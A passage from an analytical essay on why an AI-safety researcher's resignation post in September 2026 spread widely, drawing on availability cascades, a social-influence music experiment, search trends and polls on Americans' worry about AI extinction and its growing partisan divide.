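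The letter asked the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, which is duller than saying that two companies are gambling with people's lives. It also had 1,100 signatories instead of one person with a story. Its lack of success counts against the idea that any insider's warning would have spread widely after the Hugging Face attack. But fuller accounts of the attack came out only in August, and the letter may have made Coxon's colleagues more willing to speak in September.

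The public seems willing to believe some insiders. In a Politico poll taken a few days after Coxon's post, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Yet Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% had little or no trust in those leaders. Someone who has just resigned may therefore be a better messenger than a current chief executive, but that wouldn't explain why Coxon's warning fared differently from those of Leike and Sharma, who had also resigned.

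### How a warning gains strength from repetition

In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how the availability heuristic, the tendency to find a claim more plausible when it comes to mind easily, can produce what they called an availability cascade. Each time people repeat a claim, it comes to mind more easily, so more people find it plausible and repeat it, without any new evidence. One of their main examples was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a buried chemical dump. They argued that public alarm there in the late 1970s went well beyond the evidence that the chemicals had harmed residents' health.

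Two processes drive such a cascade. In an informational cascade, people take other people's statements as evidence. Suppose that an alarm is equally likely to be true or false, and that each person has a private hunch that is right two times out of three. Ann's hunch is that the alarm is true, and she says so. Ben's hunch is the same, and he agrees aloud. Carla's hunch is that the alarm is false, but she can infer Ann's and Ben's hunches from what they said. The odds that the alarm is true are then

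2 × 2 × ½ = 2

or two to one, so she sensibly joins them. Dan can't learn anything from Carla's statement, because she would have agreed whatever her hunch was, so he is in the same position as she was. A thousand people may end up repeating the alarm on the strength of two hunches. If the alarm is false, the chance that the first two people both get it wrong is ⅓ × ⅓, or one in nine.

By this reasoning, agreement from Coxon's colleagues is stronger evidence than a much larger number of reposts. Hubinger and Benton had seen the inside of the company and were not relying on Coxon. Strangers who reposted the thread usually had no evidence to add.

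In a reputational cascade, people say what they think will win approval, or at least avoid ridicule, whatever they privately believe. This could have kept politicians quiet about extinction for years and then led them all to speak at once, like the ten legislators in the earlier example. Within about two days of Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence. They probably already had some worry and had just learned that it was safe to voice, since two days is hardly enough time to form a considered view of AI.

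A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the reach of Coxon's post isn't evidence that he is right or that Sharma and Hinton were less right.

### Forty-eight songs in eight worlds

Some of the difference may have been luck. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts measured how much luck affects popularity. They built a website where 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs, so their choices measured each song's appeal without the influence of other people.

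The researchers randomly assigned the other participants to one of eight "worlds". Participants could see how many times others in their own world had downloaded each song, but knew nothing about the other seven worlds. Every song started with no downloads in every world, so the researchers could in effect rerun history eight times with the same songs.

When people could see the download counts, popular songs became more popular and unpopular ones less so. Different songs also succeeded in different worlds. "Lockdown" ranked 26th of the 48 songs among people who chose alone, but first in one world and 40th in another. Both effects were stronger in a second version of the experiment, in which the website listed the songs in order of downloads, much as a social media platform moves popular posts up the screen. Appeal still mattered, because the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely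 did well, but the songs in between could finish almost anywhere in the rankings.

Perhaps a few influential accounts happened to notice Coxon's post in its first hour and missed Sharma's, and people then shared Coxon's partly because it was already popular. The experiment shows that such accidents can matter a great deal. It doesn't show that one happened here, because its songs were identical in every world, while the three researchers wrote different things at different times.

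### Why the Coxon post can't settle the question

To separate luck from the other causes, someone would have to post Coxon's thread again in several copies of September 2026, some without the Hugging Face attack, some without Hubinger's reply and some unchanged. If views in the unchanged copies ranged from 1 million to 200 million, luck alone could explain the gap between Coxon and Sharma. Nobody can run that experiment, and three view counts are too few to estimate the separate effects of wording, colleagues' support, public mood, recent events and luck, all of which differ between the three posts.

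Looking back from a success makes this worse. Lichtenberg starts with a post that spread widely and looks for what was special about it, but every post is special in some way. A fairer comparison would cover every safety-related resignation from a leading AI company since 2023, including those hardly anybody noticed. If the typical view count rose in the spring of 2026, hostility to data centres would look more important; if it rose only after July, the incidents would. If most posts after July still got very few views, Coxon's wording or luck would be the better explanation.

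### What people searched for

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* is the source of the earlier finding that few people looked up "AI extinction" or "AI regulation". Its Google Trends charts cover worldwide searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the 22-word statement came out. Searches for "AI suicide" rose when three deaths were in the news: a Belgian man's in April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer's in October 2024 and Adam Raine's in August 2025. Of the three, only the news of Raine's death coincided with a noticeable rise in searches for "AI regulation".

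Searches for "AI extinction" also rose slightly in August 2025, which *From Catastrophic to Concrete* attributes to interest in the suicides. If that is right, the rise is weak evidence that news about one death led a few people to look up a much larger danger, as campaigners who begin with present harms hope will happen.

Google Trends sets the highest point on a chart to 100 and scales everything else to match, so it doesn't show the number of searches. If "AI extinction" peaks at 100 on its own chart, the same peak would appear as 2 beside a term that peaks 50 times as high. A nearly flat line may therefore represent many people. Trippenbach and colleagues also warn that search patterns are volatile and don't predict lasting mobilisation.

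The search data end a year before Coxon resigned. Anyone can extend the chart, but it could miss people alarmed by his thread, who may have searched for his name or "will AI kill us" rather than "AI extinction".

### Was the worry new?

Many Americans were worried about extinction before any of these resignations. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov repeated the question that November, 43% were. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that 36% were in a late 2024 survey with almost the same wording. Worry seems to have been higher in the spring of 2023, just after the open letter asking for a pause, and lower once the news turned to other subjects, rather than rising steadily until 2026.

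By 2026 the figure had gone up again, at least among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Assuming liberals make up about 30% of adults, their change alone would add nearly six points to the national figure. But a comparison between 2023 and 2026 can't show how much of the rise came after Coxon's post.

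Other polls suggest that much of the pessimism about AI came earlier. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than in April 2025. At the end of September the figure was 53%, which Quinnipiac calls little changed. So the attack on Hugging Face, Coxon's post and weeks of news coverage did not raise this general pessimism. The question is about daily life, though, and someone could become more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to do them more harm day to day.

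YouGov's 46% from 2023 and Quinnipiac's 73% from September 2026 don't establish that fear of extinction has risen sharply, because the two polls asked different questions. Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", and a person can agree with that without expecting AI to end the human race. "Concerned" is also ambiguous in both questions, because people can be concerned about a risk they think unlikely.

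The Politico poll asked instead about the size of the risk. Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults for it between 13 and 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Together they make up the 63% in the headlines. The largest of the three groups chose "moderate", which might mean a 5% chance to one person and a 40% chance to another.

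The magazine The Argument had polled 3,008 voters a little over three months before Coxon's post. About a quarter thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. We can't subtract that quarter from Politico's 63%, because "likely" is much stronger than "moderate risk". The poll confirms that a substantial minority already held the belief Coxon described and that few of them treated it as a priority.

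These polls suggest that a worry many people already had became much easier to talk about in September, and that some groups, particularly liberals, have also become more worried since 2023. The post may have contributed to the increase, but no published polls included the same extinction question for comparable samples in both the first and third weeks of September.

### Whether AI is becoming a partisan issue

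Political party used to make very little difference to views on AI risk. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities found that support for pausing some AI research did not vary with political identity. As late as October 2025, Clearer Thinking found no significant link between political alignment and overall concern about AI, although conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. Demographics, including politics, explained only 8% of the differences in people's concern.

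The table shows later results beside YouGov's from 2023. The columns mix ideology, party and 2024 vote, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Poll | Opinion | Left | Right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% | 45% | −3 |
| YouGov, early 2026 | Concerned that "a technology" will end humanity | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| YouGov, 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% | 44% | 17 |
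| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| Politico, September 2026 | AI development should pause | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| YouGov, September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |

The early 2026 row comes from a YouGov survey about technology in general, and the row on very serious risks comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The left is more worried in every 2026 comparison. The change in answers to YouGov's extinction question is the best evidence of a trend because the wording stayed the same. On that question, the gap grew because liberals became more worried while conservatives' level of worry stayed the same.

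Journalists who found little party difference in the Politico poll were partly right. A majority of both Trump and Harris voters saw a real danger, but Harris voters saw a somewhat bigger one. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the answers by 2024 vote. In both groups, 17% thought destruction almost certain, but 26% of Harris voters saw a significant risk, compared with 17% of Trump voters. (The Blaze's figures add up to 72% of Harris voters seeing at least a moderate risk, while The Express Tribune gives 70%. The difference is slightly more than rounding would normally explain.)

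The widest partisan gaps in the table are on how serious AI's risks are in general and whether AI is moving too fast. President Trump opposes slowing down, so Republicans' answers about speed may partly reflect whether they agree with him. Extinction may be less partisan because Republican leaders have given mixed signals on it. Trump dismisses the fear, but Cruz voiced it. The former Trump adviser Steve Bannon headlined a forum on AI with Senator Bernie Sanders in mid-September, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams.

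Warnings about present harms can divide the parties too. An Associated Press poll cited by Common Dreams found that about two-thirds of Democrats, up from about half in 2025, and about four in ten Republicans were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment. Yet around 60% of people supported limits on new data centres, regardless of party. Campaigners who want support from both parties might do better with a proposal about a particular data centre than with a general warning about the environment.

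### A month later

The latest evidence on whether the attention lasted is an AP-NORC poll, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) a month after Coxon's post. In the poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Pollsters and newspapers were still interested, and so was the public when asked, but the poll doesn't show whether people were still talking about extinction unprompted.

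Support for the strongest measures was already limited in September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred that they slow down.

The fall from 46% in April 2023 to 36% in late 2024 suggests that some of the worry will fade again. But it may last longer this time, because nothing like the Hugging Face attack had happened in 2023, and the data-centre disputes give people a local reason to keep thinking about AI. Both predictions are guesses until YouGov asks its question again after a few quiet months.

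Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota interviewed for the AP-NORC story, worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, in which, as he put it, robots came back and killed everybody. He did not know where AI would end up, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."
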